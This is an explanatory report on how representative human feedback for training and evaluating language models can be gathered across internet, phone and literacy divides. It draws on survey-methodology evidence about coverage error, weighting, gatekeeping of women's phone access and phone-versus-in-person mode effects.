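# Measuring values across connectivity and literacy divides for globally representative AI feedback

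## What representative feedback means and who is hard to reach

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only on text writes fluently but may repeat itself, ignore instructions or produce harmful material. Developers therefore add a stage in which people rate single outputs or choose between several. These judgments are called human feedback. Researchers also compare the opinions a model expresses with those people give in surveys. In both cases, a sample of people represents a much larger group. Feedback is representative when the sample's answers are close to those the whole group would have given, which is hard to achieve when some of the group have no internet connection or cannot read.

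### How judgments train and test a model

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a prompt, such as a question about a child's fever, and picks the better of two answers from the model. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, usually a second neural network, which scores answers, until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. They then train the language model to write answers that earn high scores. The raters are usually no longer involved in this last step, and the reward model's scores replace their judgments on prompts they never saw.

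The link between choices and scores is commonly the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Only the gap between the two scores matters. When 70% of raters choose the first answer, the gap that fits best is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and when raters split evenly, it is zero. The formula has one score per answer and no term for who is choosing. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method assumes a single true reward function and treats departures from it as noise, so when raters really differ, the fitting combines their preferences in a way that is hard to see. In practice, each group's share of the raters works as a voting weight, even if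 nobody chose that weight.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, which doesn't solve the weighting problem. Another method, constitutional AI, has people write a list of principles and a model do the comparing, so it matters who writes the list. The Collective Constitutional AI project took its principles from public deliberation. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

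A value evaluation compares a model's answers with people's answers instead of training the model on them. A researcher asks the model a survey question many times, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life, and records how often it chooses each option. The researcher then compares these shares with a reference distribution, the shares of people who chose each option. Suppose 60% of respondents in a country said "very important", 30% "fairly" and 10% "not at all", while the model's answers split 80, 15 and 5. A common measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is 20 percentage points, which means that 20% of the model's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

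*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists three ways for a model to reflect a diverse public: calibration of this kind (distributional pluralism), presenting a range of reasonable answers, and letting users steer the model towards a perspective. A small distance means little if the survey was skewed, because a model can match a survey that missed most villagers and still misstate what the country thinks.

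### Whose judgments should count

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raised the question of who has the right to decide what AI is aligned with, and on what basis. Survey researchers face a narrower version of this question before fieldwork begins, because they have to define a target population, the people the data are meant to describe. For language models, there are three main candidates.

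Current users are the easiest people to ask, since the developer can reach them inside the product. They also judge from experience, while someone who has never used a chatbot can only guess what would make one good. One argument is that people who do not use a product need not shape it. They lose nothing if its tone irritates them, and protection from real harm should come from firm limits, which a poll of tastes cannot supply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a rule of this sort, borrowed from John Stuart Mill: people may use AI as they wish so long as they do not use it to harm others. Personalisation strengthens the argument, because a non-user's taste matters even less if everyone gets an assistant suited to their own. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, concludes that a single reward model serves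 users unequally and that providers might do better to adapt outputs to each person.

The problem with consulting only current users is that earlier decisions about price, language and design shaped who became one. A model tuned to the people it already suits will keep putting off everyone else, and the developer may then mistake their absence for lack of interest. Outsiders can also lose out, because a nurse, a loan officer or a ministry may use a model in dealing with people who have never opened one. Mill's harm principle protects them only after somebody has decided what counts as harm, and users and outsiders may disagree about that.

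Conitzer and colleagues start instead from a stakeholder population, the people whom a system will affect. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the same idea as a bottom-up approach, in contrast to leaving the choice to experts in ethics. The approach rests on the usual democratic argument that people who live with a decision have a claim to a say in it, whether or not they own a smartphone. In practice, however, nobody has a list of the people affected by a general-purpose model. A rice farmer may be affected through a trader who uses the model to forecast prices, and such slight effects reach almost everyone. It is unclear whether people affected slightly should have as much say as those affected greatly. Some of those affected cannot answer questions at all, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need someone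 to represent them.

Representative feedback can be defined as feedback from all adults in a country or in the world. Censuses give the size and make-up of this group, and interviewers can sample households from maps and area lists. This definition also does not require predicting whom a model will affect. The best argument against it is that many respondents would be judging something they have never seen, at considerable cost per interview, and that their answers after a first encounter with a chatbot may reflect politeness or novelty more than a settled view. A worldwide average that weighted every adult equally would also lean heavily towards the most populous countries, and it would leave out teenagers who use chatbots every day.

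Which people to survey depends on what the feedback is for. Users are a sensible group to ask about length, layout and tone. The people affected have a stronger claim to be asked about what a model treats as acceptable, or how it speaks about a religion or a caste, and all adults are the closest measurable substitute for them. If an evaluation reports how close a model's values are to those of "Kenya" or "India", its reference distribution has to cover the people of that country, because the label refers to them.

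Even with a perfect sample, someone would still have to choose how to combine people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three reasonable voting rules produce three different winners. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that collective control also depends on who takes part at which stage, and on whether people can influence a system's objectives and design as well as supply data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that preferences themselves may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are a particular worry with poor respondents, who may have learned to want only what they can get.

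### Two families of error

Total survey error is everything that makes a survey's result differ from the truth about the target population. It includes errors in who answers and errors in what they say.

Errors in who answers begin with the sampling frame, the list or procedure used to find respondents. Conitzer and colleagues name Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge among the recruitment routes developers have used for human feedback. All of these find paid workers through the internet, so a frame built on them leaves out everyone offline and produces coverage error. Sampling error comes from questioning only some members of the frame, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonresponse error arises when people who refuse or never pick up differ from those who answer. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others to match known population shares, can partly correct for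 this.

Errors in what people say can occur even if every adult takes part. A respondent may misunderstand a word, a translation may shift the meaning, or an interviewer's presence may make one answer embarrassing. These errors also include acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and mode effects, which are differences in answers caused by how people are asked rather than by what they think.

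Coverage error in an average equals the share of the population missing from the sampling frame, multiplied by the difference between the average for people inside the frame and the average for people outside it. A larger sample does not reduce this error. A million online raters would give a more precise estimate of online people's preferences than a thousand would, but the coverage error would be the same. Reducing coverage error can also increase measurement error. Sending an interviewer to a village reaches people missing from the frame, but the interviewer's presence can affect their answers.

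### What each survey mode asks of the respondent

The survey mode is the way a question is put and answered. Each mode shuts out different people.

| Survey mode | Phone and data | Electricity | Reading | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | None; the interviewer brings any device | None | None, if the interviewer reads aloud | The interviewer hears every answer, and relatives may listen in |
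| Phone call | Any phone with a voice signal | Enough to charge a phone | None | Bystanders hear the answers but seldom the questions |
| Recorded voice | Any phone with a voice signal | Enough to charge a phone | None, but the respondent must recognise the number keys | Good with key presses, since nobody hears an answer |
| Text message | Any phone with a signal | Enough to charge a phone | Reading and typing | Messages stay on a phone that others may share |
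| Web form | An internet-enabled device and paid data | More frequent charging | Reading, scrolling and tapping | Good on one's own device, poor on a borrowed one |

Human feedback is harder to collect through these modes than answers to an ordinary opinion question, because the respondent has to compare two chatbot answers, each perhaps several paragraphs long. A single text message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet and 70 in many other scripts, too few for most chatbot answers. Two 200-word answers take about three minutes to read aloud, and the listener must remember the first while hearing the second. A design that works well on a laptop may therefore need shorter answers, or one answer at a time, to be usable over a phone line. Those changes produce a different kind of data from the data collected on the web.

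### The size of the divides

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion remain offline (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, it is 79% for men and 74% for women, 82% for urban residents and 63% for rural residents, and 86% for people aged 15 to 24 and 74% for everyone else.

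Suppose that 70% of people online prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, but only 20% of people offline do. A sample of raters recruited on the web will show a 70% preference for bluntness. Worldwide, where 76% of people are online, the true figure would be 58%, so the web sample exaggerates the preference but gets the majority right. In a low-income country where 32% are online, the true figure would be 36%, and a reward model fitted to the web sample would steer training toward the answer that most people there reject.

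The low-income figure is uncertain. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* (UN DESA, September 2025) put internet use in low-income countries at 27%. Two months later ITU (2025) gave 23%, and the current figure, published a year after that, is 32%. Actual use is unlikely to have fallen and risen this quickly. Much of the difference probably comes from ITU's revisions of past estimates as new data arrive and from changes in which countries count as low-income. Anyone who weights a sample by internet access in the poorest countries is using a target that may be off by several percentage points.

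Mobile phones reach more people than the internet does. ITU finds that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, but ownership ranges from over 95% in high-income countries to 57% in low-income ones. A phone survey in a low-income country could reach many people whom a web survey misses, but would still leave out more than two in five people.

Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. ITU reports that at least a 3G network reaches 97% of the world's population. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, counts more than 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. Of these, 3.1 billion live within range of mobile broadband, a group GSMA calls the usage gap, and only about 300 million live outside it. In Africa, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026), networks cover 92% of the population, but 28% use mobile internet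 on their own device. Cost is the main obstacle. For the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, a basic internet-enabled handset cost 44% of average monthly income at the end of 2025, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Lending respondents a device would therefore help a feedback project in such places much more than building masts would.

GSMA counts 4.8 billion mobile internet users, well below ITU's 6.3 billion, because it includes only people who use their own device. TelecomLead's *Mobile Internet Adoption Surges in 2024, But 3.1 bn People Remain Offline* explains part of the difference: another 710 million people went online through shared or secondary devices. ITU counts these people as online, but a web panel designed for people with a private device and a personal account could easily miss them.

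GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) reports face-to-face surveys of adults in 15 low- and middle-income countries, which show how much the choice between phone and web surveys affects who can be reached within a country. In rural Ethiopia, 70% of adults own a mobile phone, 26% own one that can go online and 15% use mobile internet. In rural Tanzania, the figures are 90%, 37% and 34%. A phone call could reach most adults in either place, but a web form could reach only a minority. In rural Bangladesh, 54% own an internet-enabled phone but only 30% use mobile internet. In rural Indonesia, more people use mobile internet (68%) than own a suitable phone (65%), because some borrow one.

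Literacy is the other large divide. UNESCO counts 739 million young people and adults without basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to UN DESA. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts adult literacy at 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. There are 93 literate women for every 100 literate men globally, and 84 in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia.

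Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) describes the measure behind these counts as the share of people who report that they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone who can do that may still be unable to weigh two long passages about contract law or vaccination. The number of adults who could not comfortably do written feedback tasks must therefore be larger than 739 million, though literacy statistics do not measure how much larger.

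### Four barriers that overlap

The same people often face barriers of connectivity, literacy, language and unfamiliarity with surveys, but each barrier calls for a different remedy. An interviewer with a tablet solves the connectivity problem but does not help a respondent who cannot read. Recorded speech helps that respondent if it is in a language they understand well. Many people who can read learned to do so in a national or colonial language but discuss family, religion and politics in another. A web form in the language they learned to read in may get fluent answers to practical questions but stilted ones to moral questions.

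Familiarity is the least visible of the four. People learn from schooling, form-filling and earlier surveys how to use a seven-point scale, make a hypothetical choice or give a stranger an opinion "with no right or wrong answer". Chatbots have their own conventions. In GSMA's 2024 fieldwork, 48% of adults in rural Rwanda had not heard of mobile internet. An interviewer who asks them to rate an assistant's reply must first explain what an assistant is, and that explanation may affect the rating. Being online does not guarantee familiarity either. According to the UN Statistics Division, in the countries that report such data, 84% of internet users have at least basic skills in communicating online, but only 59% in creating digital content and 57% in staying safe.

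The data on women also show that these barriers are distinct. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women and 595 million men do not use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). Lower literacy and income account for some of the difference, but GSMA's earlier research found that women remain less likely to use mobile internet even when their education, income, literacy and employment are similar to men's. Restrictive social norms are one likely reason. They also affect privacy, because a woman who borrows a relative's phone to answer a survey may have to answer within that relative's hearing. A researcher who compares the values of online and offline respondents is therefore comparing groups that also differ in sex, schooling, language and experience with questionnaires. Unless the survey records each of these separately, the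 researcher cannot attribute a difference in values to the internet.

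## Comparisons of phone and web samples with the whole population

The rule that coverage error equals the share of people missed times the difference between them and the people reached follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of the target population that the survey reaches, A the average answer of the people it reaches and B the average answer of everyone else. The true average is pA + (1 − p)B, but the survey reports A. Its error is therefore

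A − [pA + (1 − p)B] = (1 − p)(A − B)

Researchers can usually estimate the share missed, 1 − p, from a census or a household survey. The difference, A − B, is harder to estimate because the phone or web survey has no answers from the people it missed. The same formula works for nonresponse.

### What weighting repairs and what it leaves

In a hypothetical country, 32% of adults are online, which is the current figure for low-income countries. Researchers ask whether a chatbot should tell people to consult their family before a big decision, and 50% of online adults and 70% of offline adults agree. Agreement among all adults is 0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 70 = 63.6%. A web survey finds 50%, which is 13.6 percentage points too low.

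The researchers notice that 80% of their online respondents went to school, compared with only 46% of the whole population. They therefore weight each schooled respondent by 0.46/0.80 = 0.575 and each unschooled respondent by 0.54/0.20 = 2.7. Among the respondents, 45% of the schooled and 70% of the unschooled agree, so the weighted estimate is 0.46 × 45 + 0.54 × 70 = 58.5%. This is closer to the true figure but still 5.1 points too low.

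The rest of the error remains because weighting treats offline people as if they held the same opinions as online people with the same schooling. In this example, 30% of offline adults went to school, so 62.5% of all offline adults would agree if that were true, but 70% do. This 7.5-point gap, multiplied by the 68% of adults who are offline, gives the remaining 5.1 points of error. Offline people who went to school may be older, poorer or further from a town than online people who did, and any of these differences could go with a different opinion. Researchers can also weight by age, wealth and district, but only if they have reliable population figures and enough respondents of each kind.

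Weighting also costs precision, because a few heavily weighted people now drive the result. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 800 respondents weighted at 0.575 and 200 at 2.7, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,722.5, or about 580. The margin of error on the weighted estimate is roughly 4 points either way, so the researchers would report a range of 54.5% to 62.5%, which excludes the true figure.

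### Phone surveys of African households

When the pandemic stopped fieldwork in 2020, the World Bank and its partners in several African countries phoned households that interviewers had recently visited in person. This was an unusually good test of phone samples because the earlier visits had recorded the schooling, wealth and housing of the households that the phone surveys missed. *Reducing Bias in Phone Survey Samples* (Ambel, McGee and Tsegay, 2021) uses these records to examine which households were missed in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda.

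The interviewers had a phone number for 73% of households in Malawi and Uganda, 79% in Ethiopia and 99% in Nigeria. Only 76% of Nigerian households owned a mobile phone, but coverage there was higher partly because the earlier survey had also collected numbers for contacts outside the household. Interviewers completed interviews with 60% of the households they tried to call in Ethiopia, 65% in Nigeria, 74% in Malawi and 93% in Uganda.

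In Ethiopia, 52% of all household heads could read and write. The share was 59% among households with a phone number, 64% among those that interviewers reached, and still 64% among those that completed an interview. Missing phone numbers and failed calls therefore each caused about half of the literacy gap between the sample and the population, and refusals caused almost none of it. In Nigeria, where nearly every household had a number, failed calls caused most of the distortion. The phone samples in all four countries over-represented better-off households. In Malawi, the poorest fifth of households made up only 8% of those interviewed.

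Ambel and colleagues then tested how well weighting could correct this. For Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda, they estimated each household's chance of being in the phone sample from its recorded characteristics and gave more weight to the kinds of household that had been hard to reach. For Nigeria, they adjusted the weights until the sample matched the earlier survey on chosen characteristics. Both methods worked well. In Ethiopia, 52.3% of household heads had no schooling, and the phone survey estimate was 38.4% with basic weights and 51.2% with adjusted weights. In Nigeria, no significant differences remained.

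The weights removed less of the bias in characteristics that the researchers had left out of the adjustment. In Ethiopia 55.9% of households had electricity, and the phone survey's estimate was 71.1% before adjustment and 63.3% after it. Schooling was in the Ethiopian model and electricity wasn't, which is probably why the gap in schooling almost closed while the gap in electricity only halved. Opinions usually can't be included in the adjustment either, because there is no population figure to adjust them to. Weighting may well correct opinions less than it corrected electricity, because electricity depends heavily on wealth and location, which were both in the model, and many opinions are harder to predict from either.

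### From households to individuals

A person can represent a household well without being typical of its members. *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys* (Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg, 2021) compares respondents in the same four countries with all adults (everyone aged 15 and over). Household heads were 74% to 83% of respondents, but only 33% to 39% of adults. In Nigeria, women were 27% of respondents and 52% of adults. In Uganda, respondents were nearly balanced by sex, but people aged 15 to 24 were 6% of respondents and 38% of adults.

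The interviewers' instructions explain only part of this. The surveys in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda targeted the household head, explicitly or in effect. In Malawi, interviewers called each household's numbers in random order, but 79% of respondents were still household heads. Heads are more likely to own a phone, and Brubaker and colleagues suggest that other phone owners may have passed the call to them.

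Brubaker and colleagues built a further set of weights from each adult's estimated chance of being the one interviewed. These weights moved the estimates closer to the figures for all adults, among both men and women, but most of the differences remained statistically significant and the estimates became less precise. Weighting therefore removed most of the differences for questions about households, but not for questions about individuals. The less encouraging result is the relevant one here because opinions belong to individuals. Brubaker and colleagues conclude that phone surveys should choose an adult at random within each household instead of accepting whoever is easiest to reach.

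*Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* by Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues (2026) reviews the World Bank's phone survey programme, drawing on more than 120 survey rounds and 200,000 interviews in six African countries. It finds that better design can reduce the bias in data about individuals, but makes interviews longer and logistics more complicated. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in Burkina Faso, Malawi and Uganda that randomly assigned households to a procedure with several respondents (Wollburg, Ambel and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Six Years Of High-Frequency Phone Surveys*).

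The review also finds that a fair number of households dropped out over the years without significantly biasing the sample. This is encouraging for developers who might want to call the same people again for feedback each time a new model comes out. But the finding doesn't cover people who were never in the sample.

### Random dialling and Facebook

Few developers will have a recent household survey to draw phone numbers from. They are more likely to dial random numbers or recruit through an online platform. *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?* (Collins, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods using 31 datasets from nine low- and middle-income countries. Most of the datasets came from the first two years of the pandemic. Some surveys dialled random numbers, some called lists from earlier in-person surveys, and others invited Facebook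 users through their news feed. The Facebook surveys collected more than 1.9 million responses. The comparison also included in-person surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that studies public opinion in Africa. The benchmarks were large official household surveys.

The table gives the average differences from the benchmark in percentage points, before and after weighting.

| Characteristic | Benchmark | Random dialling | Call lists | Facebook | In person |
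|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −5 → +3 | 0 → 0 | −16 → −6 | −3 → −4 |
| Aged 55 or over | 20% | −12 → −7 | 0 → −3 | −10 → −7 | −4 → −4 |
| Living in a major city | 36% | +9 → −3 | −5 → 0 | +29 → +31 | −2 → −2 |
| Did not complete primary school | 27% | −20 → −7 | +2 → −1 | −25 → −25 | −10 → −10 |
| Post-secondary education | 17% | +12 → 0 | +6 → +6 | +50 → +47 | −3 → −3 |
| Employed before the pandemic | 65% | +8 → +7 | +2 → +1 | No usable data | −2 → −3 |

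Of the samples compared, the Facebook samples most resemble a pool of online raters, and they matched the population worst by a wide margin. People with a primary education or less are the majority in every African country studied, but they never made up more than 5% of a Facebook sample. In Burkina Faso, only 14% of Facebook respondents were women, against 55% of the population, and even after weighting, the share of women was 21 points too low.

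Weighting did so little for schooling partly because the Facebook weights outside the United States used age, sex and region but not schooling. Including schooling would have helped only up to a point. Suppose that people who did not finish primary school are 27% of a population and 2% of a sample. Each of them would have to count 13.5 times, and by Kish's formula 1,000 answers would be only as informative as about 240 unweighted ones. That loss is acceptable with a million responses. The bigger worry is that people who use Facebook without having finished primary school are probably unusual among people with so little schooling, yet after weighting they would represent all the others.

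The random-dialling weights did include schooling, and they removed most of the error in it. They barely reduced the error in employment, which Collins and colleagues regard as arguably the best test because it shows whether a survey accurately measures something researchers want to know. Collins and colleagues conclude that weighting after the fact made little difference overall. Ambel and colleagues' more favourable result came from a less demanding test. The African household surveys supplied dozens of facts about the households that the phone surveys had lost, whereas random dialling provides no information about people who don't answer. Many of the characteristics on which Ambel and colleagues' weights did well had also been used to build them.

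The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks were on average three years older than the surveys, so some differences may reflect real change. The projects also asked about employment over different periods, from one to four weeks. Neither problem could produce a 50-point gap in higher education.

The in-person column matters for value evaluations because in-person surveys often supply the reference distribution. Yet Afrobarometer's in-person samples underrepresented people who had not finished primary school by 10 percentage points, and weighting did not change this gap.

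### Calls that nobody answers

Response rates to random dialling varied widely by place. Warren (2022), in *Representativeness in LMIC RDD surveys*, reports 59% in Burkina Faso, 45% in Rwanda, 21% in Ghana, 15% in Kenya and 6% in Mexico City. Most nonresponse came from calls that never reached anyone who could take part. Refusals were 10% or less everywhere except Nigeria, where they reached 26%. In-person surveys get much higher response rates, averaging over 90% in the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running international programme.

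A low response rate does not by itself bias a survey if the people who answer think like those who don't. In rural India, the two groups differ at least in wealth. *Patchy signals* (Hersh, Nair and colleagues, 2021) reports that an in-person survey in 2019 failed to interview about 6% of its sample. A year later, more than 57% of the people drawn from the same list did not respond to phone calls, and those who did not respond were poorer on average than those who did.

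The survey mode also affects who completes a phone survey. Greenleaf (2020), in *Automated and Interviewer-Administered Mobile Phone Surveys in Burkina Faso*, reports on 1,766 women with phones who were randomly assigned to a live interviewer or to a recorded voice that a person introduced. Half of the women in the live group completed the survey, compared with 20% in the recorded group. Most of the difference came from women who agreed to take part but didn't finish, 23% in the recorded group and 2% in the live group. In the recorded group, 12% of women who had never been to school finished, compared with 28% of those with secondary education.

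The recorded survey had only 17 questions, most of them yes-or-no. A recorded feedback task, in which respondents compare two chatbot answers, could easily lose even more of the women who never went to school, and they are the people a developer would be using the phone to reach.

### Shared phones and gatekeepers

Many people who don't own a phone could still be called on one belonging to someone they live with, which phone ownership figures don't show. *Proxy Coverage of Mobile Phone Surveys in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Elkasabi, 2025) analysed in-person surveys of people aged 15 to 49 in eight countries. Between 13% (Nepal) and 25% (Tanzania) had no phone of their own but lived with someone who did. In all eight countries, this group was larger than the group with no phone in the household (17% versus 2% in Senegal, for example). People who depended on a relative's phone were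 more likely to be female, younger, less literate and rural, and they tended to be wives, daughters and sons of the household head.

Elkasabi recommends treating each phone as a way to reach everyone in the household, which in theory would remove most of the coverage error in countries like Senegal. This depends on the person who answers handing over the phone. In two surveys in rural India, Hersh and colleagues found that men answered 63% and 71% of the time. When the interviewer asked for someone of the opposite sex, the person who answered passed the phone on in only 7.5% to 11.1% of cases.

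It is not clear how much of this is due to men controlling whom women talk to. Hersh and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how often they passed the phone, and note that husbands and wives are often in different places during the day. However, *Reflections on reaching women over the phone in rural India*, by IDinsight, which ran these surveys, reports that men refused to pass the phone to women 11 percentage points more often than women refused to pass it to men. Both findings can be true, because an outright refusal is only one reason a call fails to reach the other person.

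Persistent follow-up helps phone surveys reach women. In surveys that had set out to interview women in half of the households, women made up 21% to 38% of respondents when interviewers took whoever was available. The share rose to 43% in a later survey, when interviewers made appointments and called up to seven times. That survey also used an all-female team, so the call-backs may not explain the whole increase. In a separate survey of pregnant women and new mothers, households refused male interviewers twice as often as female ones (12% against 6%).

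*Can I Interview Her?* (Sharma, Chouhan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of gatekeeping, in which an interviewer has to get past someone else to reach the respondent. Interviewers in India tried to phone 23,353 women who had left home to marry, using numbers supplied by their original families. Only 41% of the numbers belonged to the woman herself. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 56% to 65% of cases involved a gatekeeper. When the phone was shared, 88% of attempts produced no interview.

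A woman was most likely to give the interview herself when the call went to her own phone. She did so in 38% of cases, against 29% when the number was her husband's or the household head's and 9% when the phone was shared. Calls to a husband or household head led to an interview more often (51%, against 46% for calls to the woman's own phone), but in many of these interviews somebody else answered on her behalf. A husband can report how many rooms the house has, but he can't answer for his wife when the question is which of two answers she prefers, so for human feedback an interview by proxy is a nonresponse.

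The odds of a proxy interview were 83% higher with male interviewers than with female ones, and 91% higher with interviewers who said they found men easier to interview. Older and more educated women were more likely to answer for themselves. Even when a survey meets its quota of women, those who answer may therefore be mostly women with more independence at home.

Women who answer phone surveys may not have privacy. Hersh and colleagues report that relatives often told women to answer on speakerphone, and cite researchers in India who found that only about 35% of respondents could find a private place to answer questions about conflict at home. Phone interviews can still suit women with little free time. In *Women's participation in mobile phone surveys in Mozambique*, many interviewees preferred the phone to a visit because it was more flexible and took less time.

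### Almost no one compared attitudes

These comparisons all show who is missing, but they provide much less evidence on whether the missing people think differently, which the coverage formula also depends on. Ambel and colleagues compared welfare and household characteristics, Brubaker and colleagues compared schooling, work and family position, and Collins and colleagues compared demographics and employment. Sharma and colleagues studied a survey about household members, schooling, work and assets.

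*High-frequency phone surveys on COVID-19* (Gourlay, Kilic and colleagues, 2021) reports that later rounds of the World Bank's phone survey programme asked about attitudes to vaccination. But the in-person surveys used as the benchmark took place before the pandemic, so they did not ask the households that the phone survey missed about COVID-19 vaccines.

The survey behind *Persisting Prejudice* shows that random dialling can be used in India to study sensitive opinions, in this case about caste and gender. Interviewers were always the same sex as the respondent, and they began by asking whoever answered to list the men or women in the household. This avoids some of the problems with surveying household heads, but the survey still reached only people with access to a mobile phone. The team also had no Marathi-speaking interviewers during its fieldwork in Mumbai, so it interviewed no women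 there.

Hersh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether one household member's answers can represent another's. In one survey round, they tried to interview both a man and a woman in each home. The two tended to give similar answers about how risky COVID-19 was and where they got their news, but their answers differed on other matters, such as why their unpaid work had increased. If that pattern holds more widely, the bias from interviewing only household heads will be small for some opinions and large for others, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey of household heads alone.

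Even if researchers haven't measured how the people they reached differ from those they missed, they can still work out how wrong a result might be. The phone survey in Ethiopia interviewed 48% of the households in the original sample. Suppose 60% of those interviewed agreed with a statement. If nobody in the other 52% agreed, the true figure would be 29%, and if everybody did, it would be 81%. If the two groups differed by a more plausible 10 points, the survey's figure would be off by about 5 points.

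A fairly small survey can measure the difference. In the invented country, suppose the researchers keep their 1,000 web answers, interview a random sample of 300 offline adults in person, and weight the two results by the true population shares, 32% online and 68% offline. On average this gives the correct 63.6%, with a margin of error of just under 4 points, about the same as for the weighted web survey that was 5 points off. Interviewing several people in each village to save on travel would widen the margin, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Even so, the 300 interviews would improve the estimate more than any number of additional web responses.

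## Experiments on asking the same question in different ways

In the invented country, adding 300 in-person interviews with offline adults to 1,000 web answers gives the right national estimate only if people would give an interviewer the same answer they would give a web form. Suppose an interviewer's presence raises agreement by 10 points. The offline group's 70% becomes 80%, the national estimate rises from 63.6% to 70.4%, and the gap between online and offline people appears to be 30 points instead of 20. Weighting cannot remove this error, because it only corrects for who is in the sample. To detect the error, researchers have to ask comparable people the same question in different ways.

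### One question, two interviews

*The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality* (Castaing, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank experiment in rural Nigeria that asked households the same questions by phone and in person. The team gave a phone and SIM card to 937 households in 105 farming areas. In early 2024 it set out to interview each household once each way about 20 outcomes, including health, work, food, well-being and control over one's life. The team randomly assigned 464 households to have the phone interview first and 473 to have the in-person interview first. The two interviews were just under six days apart on average.

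The design gives two estimates of the mode effect. The between-person estimate uses only first interviews, and compares 420 people who began by phone with 432 who began in person. Chance decided who was in which group, so their true averages should be about the same, and no earlier interview could have affected their answers. The within-person estimate subtracts each person's in-person answer from the same person's phone answer. If Y* is the true answer, and e_P and e_F are the errors by phone and face to face, then

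(Y* + e_P) − (Y* + e_F) = e_P − e_F

Comparing the two answers cancels out the true answer, provided it did not change in those six days. Because the order was random, having answered before should affect both modes equally, if at all, and the team found no sign of an effect. Coverage error cannot explain the results, since every household had a phone. Similar households that received no phone gave similar answers in person, so the gift of a phone did not seem to change what people reported.

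### What changed over the phone

The median difference between phone and in-person answers was 18% of the in-person average in the first estimate and 17% in the second. Reported COVID-19 vaccination was 33% in person and 54% by phone, and the share of households reporting a business was 56% in person and 84% by phone. Reports of any health spending in the past year were roughly three times as common by phone.

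Percentage changes in an average score mean little for opinion questions, because they depend on how the researcher numbers the options. The average score for one statement about control rose by 34% on a scale from 1 to 3, but the same answers numbered 0 to 2 would show a rise of 85%. The share of people choosing each option is easier to interpret. The survey asked people whether they agreed, disagreed or neither with three statements: that accidental happenings largely control their life, that their own actions determine it, and that others in the household mostly determine it. Across the three statements, 32.3% of in-person answers were "agree", compared with a share 34.7 percentage points higher by phone.

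Agreement rose for all three statements, by roughly 37, 22 and 38 points, although the second is hard to reconcile with the other two. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, would produce this pattern. It may not be the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the extra agreement came from people who had said "neither" in person. Someone who hears three options once, over a poor phone line, may forget the middle one. The share who disagreed did not fall for the statement about one's own actions, but it fell by 12 and 20 points for the other two, which a forgotten middle option does not explain.

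In the statistical model that Castaing and colleagues used to separate the three options, "agree" was 32.1 points higher by phone than in person, "neither" was 22.5 points lower and "disagree" was 9.6 points lower. The usual distance measure puts the two sets of answers 32.1 points apart. In a value evaluation, a language model that matched the phone answers perfectly would therefore appear 32 points away from the same villagers' in-person answers.

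By phone, people answered yes to yes-or-no questions 19 points more often and rounded numbers such as hours worked 12 points more often. On a ladder with ten steps from worst off to best off, about 6% of in-person answers were at the very top or bottom, and interviewing by phone raised that share by 17 to 19 points. People interviewed by phone also placed themselves about 0.8 steps lower today, but 0.6 steps higher when asked where they would be in five years. A tendency to agree cannot explain the ladder results, because the question contains no statement to agree with. Castaing and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention over the phone, which would fit the rounding and the extreme answers, but they did not measure attention.

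### How much of the disagreement is chance

Averages hide many of the changes in people's answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Reported illness was only 7 percentage points higher by phone, but 23% of people reported an illness by phone and not in person, and 16% reported one in person and not by phone. A question about harm from extreme weather showed no average difference, although 71% of people changed their answer.

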